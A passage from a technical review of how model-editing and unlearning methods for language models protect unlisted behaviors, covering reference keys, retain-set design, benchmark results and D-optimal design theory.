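BetaEdit restores the preservation penalty that AlphaEdit dropped, since the approximate projection no longer makes it zero. It also treats earlier edits as knowledge to protect. At step t the protected matrix is

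C = λ₁K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + … + Kₜ₋₁Kₜ₋₁ᵀ,

and the update is

Δₜ = RₜKₜᵀPₜ(λ₂I + (KₜKₜᵀ + C)Pₜ)⁻¹.

The projection Pₜ now comes from C, and the editor recomputes it about every 1,000 edits. The preservation set grows with each edit. Liu, Liu and Li prove that keeping the earlier keys also reduces the total weight change if the edits do not conflict. This helps explain why keeping them preserves general abilities as well as past edits.

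The table shows the percentage of 10,000 edits that each method got right when it applied them one at a time. ZsRE is a second dataset, made of questions and answers. MEMIT and AlphaEdit also kept the keys of earlier edits in these runs.

| Model | Dataset | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | CounterFact | 0 | 0 | 73.2 |
| | ZsRE | 93.2 | 0 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | CounterFact | 0 | 0 | 78.5 |
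| | ZsRE | 90.0 | 0 | 92.1 |
| GPT-J-6B | CounterFact | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |
| | ZsRE | 0 | 88.3 | 92.5 |

Of the three, only BetaEdit worked in every row. Whether MEMIT or AlphaEdit does better depends on the model, so a developer could not have predicted from one model which would fail on another. Removing the leakage penalty from BetaEdit reduced its success on LLaMA-3-8B to zero after only 5,000 CounterFact edits, but made almost no difference on GPT-J.

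BetaEdit still damaged the models substantially. On CounterFact's test of unrelated facts, LLaMA-3-8B gave the correct answer as its first choice 21.8 percent of the time before editing and 10.2 percent after 10,000 edits. Qwen3-4B fell from 14.0 to 3.8 percent. The edited LLaMA-3-8B scored 57.4 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, but that score does not reveal that the model had lost more than half of the facts it was supposed to keep.

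Leakage is also an imperfect measure of damage. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, GEDIT, with HSE, another editor that protects past edits. In some stretches of editing, GEDIT disturbed the reference keys more in total than HSE did but preserved unrelated facts better. GEDIT allows no change along the directions that the reference keys use most and tolerates more change in other directions. A total over all reference keys doesn't distinguish changes along the most-used directions from changes along the others.

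### Which constraints are necessary?

Wang and colleagues argue that AlphaEdit's stability does not come from projection. They prove that a series of edits produces the same total weight change as making all the edits at once, as long as each step keeps the earlier keys in the matrix. MEMIT can meet this condition without projection by keeping those keys.

One experiment isolated AlphaEdit's projection by dropping the keys from all edits but the latest. LLaMA-3 soon produced strings of brackets and place names. Its MMLU score fell from 0.562 before editing to 0.014 when the update relied on the projection to protect the reference keys, K₀. With the terms containing K₀ restored, including one that corrects accumulated leakage, the score was 0.548.

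In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues applied 2,000 CounterFact edits, 100 at a time, to four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. MEMIT with the earlier keys did about as well as AlphaEdit and as corrected versions of PRUNE and RECT, two methods that trim each weight change after computing it. Without the earlier keys, PRUNE's score on unrelated facts fell from 79.9 to 48.2. Their conference slides also report that perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose above 300,000 when the editor ignored past edits.

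This is good evidence that projection and trimming are unnecessary under those conditions. Developers may still need reference data, since the successful version of MEMIT keeps the penalty on K₀. The six tests of general ability were MMLU and five language tasks, such as judging sentiment or grammar, so the experiment doesn't show whether mathematical or programming ability survives.

In the BetaEdit results, MEMIT failed at 10,000 CounterFact edits on two models even though it kept the earlier keys. This still conflicts with Wang and colleagues' slides, which report a stable run of the same length. Batch size probably explains part of the difference. In batches of 100, 2,000 edits change the weights only 20 times, whereas BetaEdit's test changed them 10,000 times. In the GEDIT experiments, which varied batch size directly, AlphaEdit collapsed on LLaMA-3-8B after 10,000 single CounterFact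 edits but not after the same number in batches of 20 or 200. Developers who correct errors one by one as users report them may therefore face a greater risk of collapse.

Two other explanations of the collapse concern the weights rather than the reference keys. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing*, found that the edited matrix grows exponentially with the number of edits, because larger weights lead the editor to produce larger new values. Rescaling each new value to a fixed length stopped the growth and kept editing effective through more than 20,000 edits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, link the collapse to damage along the dominant directions of the original weight matrices, and their method filters out changes that would interfere with those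 directions. Both mechanisms could operate alongside leakage. Both remedies target general collapse, but a model can avoid collapse and still lose many individual behaviors. For example, LLaMA-3's score on unrelated CounterFact facts fell from 89.8 to 60.4 after the rescaled edits.

### What a Wikipedia sample leaves out

Even an exact constraint on K₀ would protect only what K₀ represents. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Moir* by changing the reference text while keeping the editing method the same. They made 2,000 MEMIT edits to OLMo-2-Instruct, an open model with published pretraining data. The table gives the scores after editing on HumanEval (programming), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and MMLU.

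| Source of reference keys | HumanEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Wikipedia sample | 14.0 | 35.2 | 52.7 |
| Wikipedia portion of another corpus, Dolma | 23.2 | 37.8 | 55.0 |
| The model's own pretraining mixture | 23.8 | 48.5 | 55.2 |

Reference keys from the full pretraining mixture, which includes code and mathematics, raised GSM8K scores by 13 points over keys from the standard Wikipedia sample. This fits the idea that encyclopedia text leaves mathematical reasoning unprotected. The programming result fits less well, because a different Wikipedia sample produced almost all of the improvement without adding any code. Something about the standard sample other than its subject matter must have hurt programming.

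Kwon and colleagues then stopped using outside text. Their method, Moir, prompts the model with a single random token and collects the reference keys from the text it generates. Starting from the usual beginning-of-text marker worked less well because the model kept producing stock openings such as "Certainly!". After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits in batches, Qwen3-8B scored 79.9 percent on GSM8K with self-generated reference keys and 10.9 percent with Wikipedia keys. Its scores on encyclopedic tests stayed near their original level in both cases.

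The projection was the same in both runs, so the choice of reference data determined whether the model could do arithmetic. Self-generated text also has gaps. It starts from one random token, so it will seldom include behaviors that the model shows only after an unusual prompt. Kwon and colleagues also warn that a model with a very narrow range of outputs would undersample its rarer abilities. They tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on six benchmarks.

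### Limiting the loss instead of the keys

AlphaEdit protects every direction that the reference keys use, even if a change along it would have no effect on the model's answers. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) instead constrains the capability loss, which is the model's average loss on reference examples. It minimizes the loss on the new facts while keeping the capability loss within ε of its original value.

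Solving this exactly would take a lot of compute, so CrispEdit uses the approximation ½ΔᵀGΔ ≤ ε, where Δ is again a list of weight changes. The matrix G measures the curvature of the capability loss, or how sharply it bends in each direction. For language models with the usual training loss, G equals the Fisher information matrix, which also determines the KL penalty for small weight changes. Training seldom reaches an exact minimum, so a plain expansion of the loss would also contain a first-order term. CrispEdit removes that term by measuring change with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts it by definition. During fine-tuning on the new facts, CrispEdit removes the components of each gradient that lie in high-curvature directions.

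G is too large to store for a billion-parameter model. For each layer CrispEdit uses the approximation

G ≈ A ⊗ S,

where A is the average of kkᵀ over the reference inputs and S is the corresponding average for the gradients at the layer's output. The symbol ⊗ means that the curvature of each combined direction is the product of one number from A and one from S. A is K₀K₀ᵀ again, apart from a scaling factor. S adds information about whether the output depends on a change, so CrispEdit can use directions that AlphaEdit has to avoid. Ikram and colleagues prove that, within one layer, AlphaEdit's exact null space is always contained in CrispEdit's.

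Their comparison applied 3,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with each method, and the model had to answer in its own words. The edit column gives the share of edited questions that received acceptable answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Method | Edits | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1 | 69.5 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
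| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 | 47.7 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 69.5 | 76.0 | 67.9 |

CrispEdit computes its capability loss on reference examples, which Ikram and colleagues took from Wikipedia in this experiment. A and S are averages over those examples, so CrispEdit, like a KL penalty, does not restrict changes that affect only unlisted behaviors.

The arithmetic score survived anyway, which is hard to reconcile with Kwon and colleagues' finding that Wikipedia keys don't protect arithmetic. Adding S may have helped, but a simpler possible explanation is that arithmetic didn't need protection. In the same comparison, fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer without projection left GSM8K at 75.5 and MMLU at 69.5, though it got fewer edits right. Arithmetic can evidently survive 3,000 edits without reference data, so its survival under CrispEdit doesn't show that the Wikipedia examples protected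 it.

As few as 100 reference examples preserved the tested abilities about as well as larger sets of up to 100,000. This is encouraging for developers with little data, but 100 Wikipedia samples cannot represent most of what the model does, so the tests are weak evidence about coverage. In a smaller experiment, an image classifier trained on handwritten digits learned to recognize clothing, and a constraint based on curvature preserved its digit recognition better than one based on activations. The reference data and the test both consisted of digits, so the experiment measured protection only for behavior that the reference data covered.

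### How a damaged model passes a locality test

A locality test, also called a specificity test, checks for side effects by querying the model on facts that the edit should not have changed. Kwon and colleagues point out that these held-out facts come from the same distribution as the edits. They are short statements about a subject and a relation, so the test cannot detect a loss of programming ability.

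Problems first appeared when the test changed slightly. CounterFact+, which Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues published in 2023, put the edited statement before an unrelated question and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. Editing methods that had looked precise on the original CounterFact test did much worse on CounterFact+. In 2024, Gu and colleagues tested tasks other than factual questions and found, according to Kwon and colleagues, that a single editing pass could reduce accuracy on them to nearly zero, even though it changed less than one percent of the parameters of Meta's first LLaMA model.

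The scoring can hide a collapse too. CounterFact's original test compares the probability of the true answer with that of the false answer from the edit, so a model that has collapsed into noise still gets about half of the comparisons right. In the experiments on weight growth, LLaMA-3 scored 49.1 on CounterFact specificity after more than 20,000 MEMIT edits, close to what a collapsed model would score, and its specificity on ZsRE was 0.2 after a similar number of edits. Some tests also give the model the correct answer so far and check each next token. Ikram and colleagues found that MEMIT did well under this kind of test, even though its edited model gave almost no acceptable answers on its own.

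Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *MedKIT*. They turned clinical trial results into statements that one cancer treatment is superior, inferior or equivalent to another, then updated five models with 283 findings published since the start of 2025, in 48 weekly batches. Each update had a locality question about a different condition within the same group of cancers.

MEMIT raised accuracy on the updates by 21 percentage points on average, while AlphaEdit lowered it by 9. Both caused large losses on the locality questions, and both damaged general abilities, default habits and instruction following, as measured with the CapTrack suite. These losses came after fewer than 300 updates, although both methods still work after thousands of updates on CounterFact.

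The form of the updates may explain the difference. BetaEdit's analysis assumes that edits do not interfere with each other, which is reasonable for CounterFact because each edit has its own subject. When Liu, Liu and Li attached the edits to the last word of the prompt, which many prompts share, LLaMA-3-8B got only 54.7 percent of 300 edits right and collapsed by 2,000 edits. Treatment comparisons also repeat the same drugs and conditions. On WikiBigEdit, a set of changing facts from Wikidata, Thede and colleagues found that MEMIT lowered locality by only 1.9 points. A developer can't assume a method's results on standard datasets will hold for a new kind of fact.

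### Facts that ought to change

An edit should also change some facts outside the target, which are called its ripple effects. For example, an edit to the president should also change the First Lady. The least-squares objective has no term for these effects. It fits the key of the edited fact and preserves the values for the reference keys, but the fact about the First Lady has a different key. If the reference text mentions the old First Lady, the constraint protects an answer that is now wrong.

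MedKIT tests how far an update spreads. If a model is updated with the finding that treatment A is inferior to treatment B, it should also answer that B is superior to A, reach the right conclusion when comparing them in its own words, and take the finding into account when it recommends a treatment. None of the 12 methods tested meaningfully improved performance on the last two tasks. MEMIT and AlphaEdit made the comparisons worse, by as much as 59 points. On WikiBigEdit, MEMIT gained 38.1 points on the edited facts but did not improve on questions that combined an edited fact with another one.

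The models gained 20 to 50 points when the prompt contained the evidence, so the questions were not too difficult for them. They lacked a way to use the edited fact in further reasoning. A standard locality test would not count this as a failure, because it measures only unwanted changes. A developer who wants a consequence of an edit to follow has to add it as another edit and remove the old answer from the reference data.

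## Which retained examples protect the rest of the model during unlearning?

Researchers who edit facts in a model usually take their reference keys from the same broad text for every edit. Unlearning researchers more often build the retain set around what the model should forget, because they expect the worst damage nearby. To make a model forget a person, they might fill the retain set with questions about that person's birthplace or colleagues. But questions can be similar in subject or only in wording, and selecting for one gives a different retain set than selecting for the other.

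### Neighbors in subject and neighbors in form

For each person to forget, *Opt-Out* (2024) selects ten neighbors, who are other people whose Wikipedia pages link to and from that person's page, favoring pages with many views. *Opt-Out* argues that a retain set of general text may not teach a model to separate a person from related information. In *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026) point out that requiring mutual links can exclude related subjects. The page on Benedetto Varchi, an Italian historian, links to Florence, his birthplace, but Florence's page does not link back. The rule therefore leaves out the city, although unlearning Varchi's birthplace could disturb what the model knows about Florence. They call Florence a direct neighbor and other Italian historians of the period indirect neighbors.

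Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, also tested syntactic neighbors, which are questions that share only a sentence form with the ones to be forgotten. "When was Donald Trump born?" is a syntactic neighbor of "When was Benedetto Varchi born?", although the two men have no connection. They made models forget individual people and measured how performance changed on several groups of retained questions. It fell most on the syntactic neighbors. When they used these neighbors as the retain set, the model kept its accuracy on questions of the same form and did at least as well on the other groups as it did with other retain sets.

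Overlapping gradients may explain this effect. The easiest way to make a model fail on a question about Varchi's birth may be to change how it answers birth-date questions in general. In that case, the gradients of two birth-date questions overlap even if they are about different people. An embedding would probably place the Varchi question closer to questions about Florence than to one about Donald Trump's birthday, so a developer who selected retained examples by meaning could leave out the Trump question, which is more vulnerable. The effect probably depends on the forget set consisting of short questions in a few repeated forms, so unlearning a novel or a collection of news articles might not produce it.

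*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) compared neighbors with general text by replacing a purpose-built neighbor set with Wikipedia text in two otherwise unchanged unlearning methods. Scores on the neighbors fell from 0.584 to 0.564 with one method and from 0.616 to 0.603 with the other, while the forget scores changed by less than 0.006. These losses are small, even though the test covered the neighbors themselves, where a neighbor set should help most.

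### One kind of neighbor or several?

Bushipaka and colleagues compared direct and indirect neighbors as retained examples. The material to forget was 98 questions about 20 little-known people with Wikipedia pages. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on all the questions, so that it knew the answers, then made it forget the answers to those 98. One retain set had 364 questions about direct neighbors, another had 1,144 about indirect neighbors, whom they chose by profession, and a third had equal numbers of each. All three also included 293 general-knowledge questions.

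The experiments used three unlearning methods. Gradient difference (GradDiff) raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the model to avoid its old answers, with a bounded loss that makes collapse less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also teaches the model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know".

All three methods preserved more general usefulness, measured on 738 separate questions, with indirect neighbors than with direct ones. The difference was largest for GradDiff. With direct neighbors, its usefulness score fell below 0.20 for 10 of the 20 people, compared with an overall score of 0.73 before unlearning. But GradDiff and NPO also forgot less with indirect neighbors, so part of the benefit may come from weaker unlearning. The equal mix did not improve both forgetting and usefulness overall, although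 the two preference methods kept somewhat more usefulness with it. Bushipaka and colleagues still recommend diverse neighbors, but their results support this only weakly. The indirect set had three times as many neighbor questions as the direct set, so its advantage could come from size alone. All their questions also followed similar sentence forms, so the experiment could not test Chang and Lee's finding.

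The size of the retain set also affects how much unlearning takes place. Bushipaka and colleagues paired every retain question with a forget question, repeating the forget questions as needed. With the full pool of 1,801 retain questions, the model trained on each forget question about 18 times per pass. When they drew only 98 retain questions per pass, the model kept its usefulness but hardly forgot anything after four passes. One run of this kind reached a forget score of 0.79 out of 1 after 100 passes, with no loss of usefulness. Much of the difference between small and large retain sets in such experiments may therefore come from how often the model is trained on the forget questions.

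How forget and retain questions are paired can also matter. Matching each person's forget questions with retain questions about the same person raised the forget score by 12 percent under direct preference optimization, with no loss of usefulness. Peleg and colleagues instead paired questions of the same form, which increased forgetting in four of their five methods but had no consistent effect on retained accuracy.

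### Sixteen distances from the Challenger disaster

Peleg and colleagues built SUITE, a dataset for training and testing, to find out how far the damage from unlearning spreads. It covers four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts to forget. The retained questions fall into tiers numbered 0 to 15 by their distance from the topic. For the Challenger disaster, tier 0 covers the shuttle itself apart from the accident, including the material on its nose cap. Tier 1 is the Columbia disaster, tier 3 is Chernobyl, and tier 10 is the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

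Tiers 0 to 10 have 50 questions each, half for training and half for testing. Tiers 11 to 15, which include the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Apollo 11 mission, have 25 each. No method trains on these five tiers, so they are a small audit set of unlisted subjects. A language model proposed the tiers and people checked them, but the order is debatable. For example, Apollo 11 is in tier 14, which places it further from a space shuttle accident than a bridge in Washington State is.

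SUITE also has probes that do not depend on subject. A syntactic probe copies the form of a forget question, so "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" becomes a question about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 meters. A lexical probe reuses a word in another sense, such as "Challenger" in a question about the depth of Challenger Deep, an ocean trench. General-knowledge questions cover unrelated facts, such as the year Julius Caesar was assassinated.

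Peleg and colleagues first made Llama-3.2-3B unlearn the disaster using a narrower training set modeled on an earlier benchmark. The retained questions in this training set came only from tiers 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly afterwards. PDU is the constrained method of Entesari and colleagues. JensUn trains the model to match the original model's outputs on the retain set, while the other three methods train it on the retain set's answers.

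| Retained questions | Original | GradDiff | NPO | PDU | JensUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–5, trained on | 27.7 | 44.9 | 76.5 | 46.4 | 26.9 |
| Tiers 1–5, held out | 36.0 | 13.6 | 20.8 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Tier 0 | 44.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Tiers 6–15 | 47.6 | 18.8 | 38.0 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| Syntactic | 36.0 | 6.0 | 26.0 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| Lexical | 70.0 | 42.0 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
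| General knowledge | 86.0 | 64.0 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 |

The first two rows show why a developer should not test a model on the retain set used to train it. NPO nearly tripled accuracy on the retain questions used in training but cut accuracy on other questions about the same subjects by more than a third. The model had memorized the retain answers, so a release test that used them would have shown an improvement. JensUn left both rows almost unchanged because training a model to match the original model's outputs does not push it toward new answers.

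Performance fell most on Tier 0 with every method, including two that the table omits. Chang and Lee got a different result, but their task was different too. They removed everything about a person, so they had no facts about that person to keep. Peleg and colleagues removed one event in the shuttle's history and tried to keep the rest, so their closest retained facts were much nearer to the target. GradDiff also reduced the model's accuracy on the syntactic questions by five-sixths, so sentence form clearly mattered here too.

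The damage could depend on capitalization. RMU, one of the omitted methods, pushes the model's internal state on forget examples toward a random vector. After training on the narrower set, the RMU model produced gibberish for all ten lexical questions containing "Challenger" but gave readable answers when the word was in lower case. The narrower set used the capitalized word only in questions to forget, so the model was not trained to preserve its answers when the word appeared in other questions.

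### What a broader retain set added

Peleg and colleagues then trained on all of SUITE, whose retain set adds tiers 0 and 6 to 10 and the syntactic, lexical and general-knowledge questions. GradDiff's accuracy across all the retained test questions rose from 23.8 to 45.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent before unlearning.

The broader retain set does not explain all of GradDiff's 21-point gain on SUITE. In the second run, Peleg and colleagues also cut GradDiff's learning rate to a tenth, doubled the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss, and added new kinds of forget question. With equal weights, GradDiff scored 41.4, so the weighting accounts for about 4 of the 21 points. The experiments do not separate the effects of the other changes.

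The comparison is cleaner for JensUn, which scored 45.7 on the narrower set and 48.8 on SUITE with the same loss weights but a higher learning rate. At a slightly lower learning rate, however, it scored only 46.3 on SUITE, which suggests that a 3-point difference could be noise. NPO's retained accuracy fell by one point on SUITE, while its forgetting improved greatly. Overall, the broader data seems to have helped, but by much less than the GradDiff figures suggest.

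The benefit is easier to see near the target. After training on the narrower set with JensUn++, a method that Peleg and colleagues developed from JensUn, the model answered none of the 25 tier-0 test questions and refused even to give the year of the shuttle's first flight. After training on SUITE, it answered 9, compared with 11 for the original model. The test questions were new to the model, so a small number of training questions about the shuttle apparently protected other facts about it. The learning rate was also modestly lower in this run, but that is unlikely to explain such a large recovery.

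Peleg and colleagues tested which kind of question helped by removing one kind at a time from JensUn++'s training while keeping the total number of training examples the same. Retained accuracy fell from 50.5 to 48.5 percent without the syntactic questions, to 49.5 without the lexical ones and to 50.0 without general knowledge. Removing the syntactic questions hurt tiers 1 to 10 more than the syntactic probe itself, which fits Chang and Lee's claim that these questions protect other groups. However, the differences are too small to rank the kinds with confidence. The largest drop, 2 points, is about 13 questions out of 650, and accuracy on the lexical probe rose when the lexical questions were removed.

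Hand-made categories like these depend on someone thinking of them. Coreset selectors such as GRACE choose the examples by calculation instead.

### How a broad benchmark hides local damage

Developers often check an unlearned model with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Peleg and colleagues made three models forget all four topics one after another, this time with the full SUITE training data, and then tested them on 2,000 MMLU questions. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the topics.

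| Model | Method | MMLU | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–10 | Tiers 11–15 | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 58.0 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 57.2 | 86.0 |
| | GradDiff | 57.2 | 17.3 | 37.2 | 47.0 | 85.0 |
| Ministral-3-3B | Original | 65.3 | 38.7 | 40.5 | 58.8 | 94.0 |
| | GradDiff | 65.6 | 12.0 | 26.2 | 38.6 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Original | 79.8 | 40.0 | 41.7 | 56.4 | 89.0 |
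| | GradDiff | 79.8 | 18.7 | 31.1 | 41.2 | 77.8 |
| | PDU | 78.5 | 13.3 | 25.2 | 30.0 | 44.0 |

GradDiff lowered the Llama model's MMLU score by less than one point, or about 16 questions, but the model's correct answers in tier 0 fell from 33 to 13 out of 75. (The Salem topic has no tier 0.) The Ministral model lost more than two-thirds of its tier-0 accuracy, although its MMLU score rose slightly.

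Averaging accounts for part of this, since losing a few facts about a space shuttle hardly affects the score on a test that ranges from law to chemistry. But it cannot explain the last row, where PDU halved Qwen's accuracy on general knowledge and barely changed its MMLU score, because those general-knowledge questions are as remote from the four topics as MMLU's are. The likelier cause is that MMLU is multiple choice, whereas SUITE requires the model to produce the answer, and a damaged model may still pick the right answer from a list when it can no longer produce it. Qwen's open-ended writing had also deteriorated badly. A language model that compared its replies with the original model's scored them 8 out of 100, where 50 would mean equal quality.

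In every GradDiff run, scores fell more on the unlisted subjects (tiers 11 to 15) than on the listed ones (tiers 1 to 10). On Llama, they fell by 10 points on the unlisted subjects and 5 on the listed ones, even though the unlisted subjects are supposedly further from the topics. Listing a subject therefore seems to have protected it somewhat, and distance alone did not protect the unlisted subjects. With JensUn and NPO, however, Llama lost about as much on the unlisted subjects as on the listed ones.

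### Is a small retain set enough?

Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, studied a different kind of nearby behavior, answering harmless questions in a setting that resembled the removed subject. They removed knowledge of biological and cybersecurity hazards, as measured by a multiple-choice test called WMDP, then asked questions such as what pigment gives plants their green color. The RMU model answered "chlorophyll" to the plain question but produced "This is a saaaa" when a note about a biosecurity review preceded it.

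Ling and colleagues tested how a hazardous question affects the answer to an ordinary question that follows it. They placed a WMDP question before each MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. RMU reduced the plain MMLU score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 58.1 to 56.5 percent. With the hazardous question in front, RMU reduced the score from 55.9 to 29.5 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. RMU pushes the model's internal states for forget examples toward a random vector. Ling and colleagues' method, RA², instead pulls them toward the nearest anchors, which are saved internal states that the model produces on retained text. It also penalizes changes to the states for retained text in a later layer. With RA², the model scored 56.6 percent on plain MMLU and 42.2 percent after a hazardous question.

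The retained text was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In one test, Ling and colleagues reportedly cut it from 500 examples to 25 with almost no change in MMLU scores. Similarly, CrispEdit found that 100 Wikipedia samples protected the tested abilities about as well as 100,000.

However, it does not show that 25 examples are enough, because MMLU scores barely change with the quality of protection in RA². When Ling and colleagues cut the number of anchors from 5,000 to 512, the plain MMLU score stayed at 56.6 percent, but the score after a hazardous question fell from 43.0 to 37.7. Direct tests of forgetting hardly changed. Reducing the weight of the retain penalty from 260 to 80 lowered plain MMLU by only 1.3 points, but lowered the score after a hazardous question by 13.7 points. The latter score had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points across ten runs of the standard method.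 With no retain penalty at all, plain MMLU fell to 26.8 percent. A little protection was therefore enough to preserve the broad score, but questions near the removed subject needed much more.

In the Zephyr runs, a passage could have up to 2,000 tokens, and every token produces an internal state that can serve as an anchor. Twenty-five long passages could therefore supply tens of thousands of states, far more than 25 short questions would. RA² also changes weights in only four of the model's layers, which may limit the damage whatever the retain set contains. A method that updates the whole model might need more examples to reach the same MMLU score.

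How many examples a developer needs depends on which behaviors have to survive and how the method uses the examples. Some methods use no retain set. Varied examples seem to be more useful than repeated ones. NPO's memorized answers show that training harder on a few questions can improve those answers without protecting anything else.

### When the forget set and the retain set overlap

Adding closer neighbors to the retain set has a cost when they depend on the same internal features as the knowledge to remove. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* makes the limit explicit for null-space projection. The method inserts a small matrix into selected layers and restricts its change E to directions that the retained examples hardly use. If N is the projection onto those directions, then E = EN. Write H for the internal representations of the forget examples. The change in the model's response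 to them is

EH = ENH,

so the update can act only on the part of H that survives the projection. If NH = 0, no permitted update can change the response to the forget examples at all.

As with fact edits, projection requires a larger weight change, and its size rises steeply as the retained and forget facts overlap more. With a retained fact at (1, 0) and a forget fact at (0.995, 0.1), shifting the response to the forget fact by 1 takes a weight change of about 10 instead of 1. A change that large can seriously damage any unlisted behavior that uses the second coordinate. If the developer also protects that behavior by listing a fact at (0, 1), projection permits no weight change, and the model cannot unlearn the forget fact.

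Like AlphaEdit, the method uses a threshold to decide which directions count as unused. A lower threshold protects the retained examples better but leaves fewer directions for forgetting.

Methods that use penalties have a similar tradeoff. When Peleg and colleagues raised the weight of GradDiff's retain loss from 2 to 5 on the Challenger topic, retained accuracy improved from 45.2 to 47.4 percent, but the number of facts that at least one form of question could still extract rose from 1 to 15 out of 25. A lower weight did not always leave fewer facts extractable, since a weight of 0.5 left 17.

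Stronger removal can be just as damaging. In RA², increasing the pull on the forget examples by a third lowered accuracy on the biology part of WMDP from 31.9 to 29.5 percent (lower means better forgetting). Accuracy on MMLU questions that followed a hazardous question fell from 44.6 to 32.6 percent, while accuracy on plain MMLU fell by 0.6 points. A developer who measured only WMDP and plain MMLU would probably have chosen the stronger setting.

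Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement*, try to ease the conflict by treating close and distant retained examples differently. In the first phase, their method raises the loss on the forget set while maintaining accuracy only on the less related examples. The second phase repairs the damage to closely related examples, using gradient projection to avoid undoing the removal. They report better retention and removal than existing methods across several tasks and model types. The order makes sense because the first phase does not have to protect the examples that most interfere with forgetting. But the second phase can repair only the closely related examples that the developer has identified, and projection cannot separate two facts that depend on exactly the same features.

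Including the closest neighbors in the retain set did not fully protect them in Peleg and colleagues' experiments either. When JensUn++ removed all four topics together from the Ministral model, none of the test questions, including deliberate attempts to get around the unlearning, could extract a forgotten fact. Overall retained accuracy fell by less than 2 points, but tier 0 accuracy fell from 38.7 to 22.7 percent, even though the retain set included questions from that tier.

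## Can a D-optimal set limit damage to behaviors it leaves out?

Most of the preservation sets described so far rest on someone's judgment about which behaviors are at risk. Statisticians who can take only a few measurements face a similar choice, and they often make it by calculation. One of their criteria, D-optimality, limits the error at unmeasured points. The same argument can limit the damage to unlisted behaviors, but only if damage depends on a behavior's feature vector in a simple way.

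### Four behaviors and two features

Suppose an intervention changes each behavior by ⟨a, u⟩, where a is the behavior's feature vector and u is an unknown vector that describes the intervention. The gradient approximation has this form, with the gradient as a and the weight change as u. Consider a candidate pool of four behaviors with two features each:

A = (1, 0), B = (0.9, 0.1), C = (0, 1), D = (0.7, 0.7).

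A and B might be two kinds of arithmetic problem, C a polite tone, and D a polite explanation of a sum.

A developer lists A and B and allows each to change by at most 0.01. The intervention u = (−0.01, 0.19) passes, because A changes by −0.01 and B by 0.9 × (−0.01) + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.01. But C changes by 0.19 and D by 0.126. If the developer lists A and C instead, with the same tolerance, neither entry of u can exceed 0.01 in size, so B can change by at most 0.01 and D by at most 0.014.

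Design theory describes a set by giving every behavior a weight ρ(a). The weights add up to 1, and a behavior outside the set has weight zero. The behaviors with positive weight form the design support. Their information matrix is

G = Σ ρ(a) a aᵀ,

where a aᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of a. When the features are loss gradients, G is a weighted version of the Fisher information matrix. A D-optimal design is a choice of weights that maximizes log det G. The determinant is large only if the chosen vectors extend well in every direction, and it is zero if they miss a direction entirely. Equal weights on A and B give a determinant of 0.0025, while equal weights on A and C give 0.25.

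A second quantity shows how poorly the set measures the worst-placed member of the pool:

g = max bᵀG⁻¹b,

with the maximum over every behavior b in the pool. In a regression with noisy measurements, bᵀG⁻¹b is proportional to the variance of the prediction at b. (Coreset theory uses a close relative, the leverage score.) With equal weights on A and B, it is 362 for C and 161 for D, so g = 362. With equal weights on A and C, it is 2 for both of them, 1.96 for D and 1.64 for B, so g = 2. The square roots match the damage in the example: √362 is about 19, and C could move by 19 times the tolerance, while √1.96 is 1.4, and D could move by 1.4 times the tolerance.

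### Finding the best weights

Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the weights that maximize the determinant also minimize the worst case. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) states that a design maximizes log det G exactly when it minimizes g, and exactly when g = d, the number of features. Some optimal design puts weight on at most d(d + 1)/2 points. With two features, equal weights on A and C give g = 2, so no other weights on these four behaviors can improve on them.

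Two facts explain the theorem. First, the ρ-weighted average of aᵀG⁻¹a over the design always equals d, so the largest value in the pool is at least d. Second, shifting a little weight to a behavior b changes log det G at the rate bᵀG⁻¹b − d. At the maximum, no shift can increase log det G, so no behavior has a value above d.

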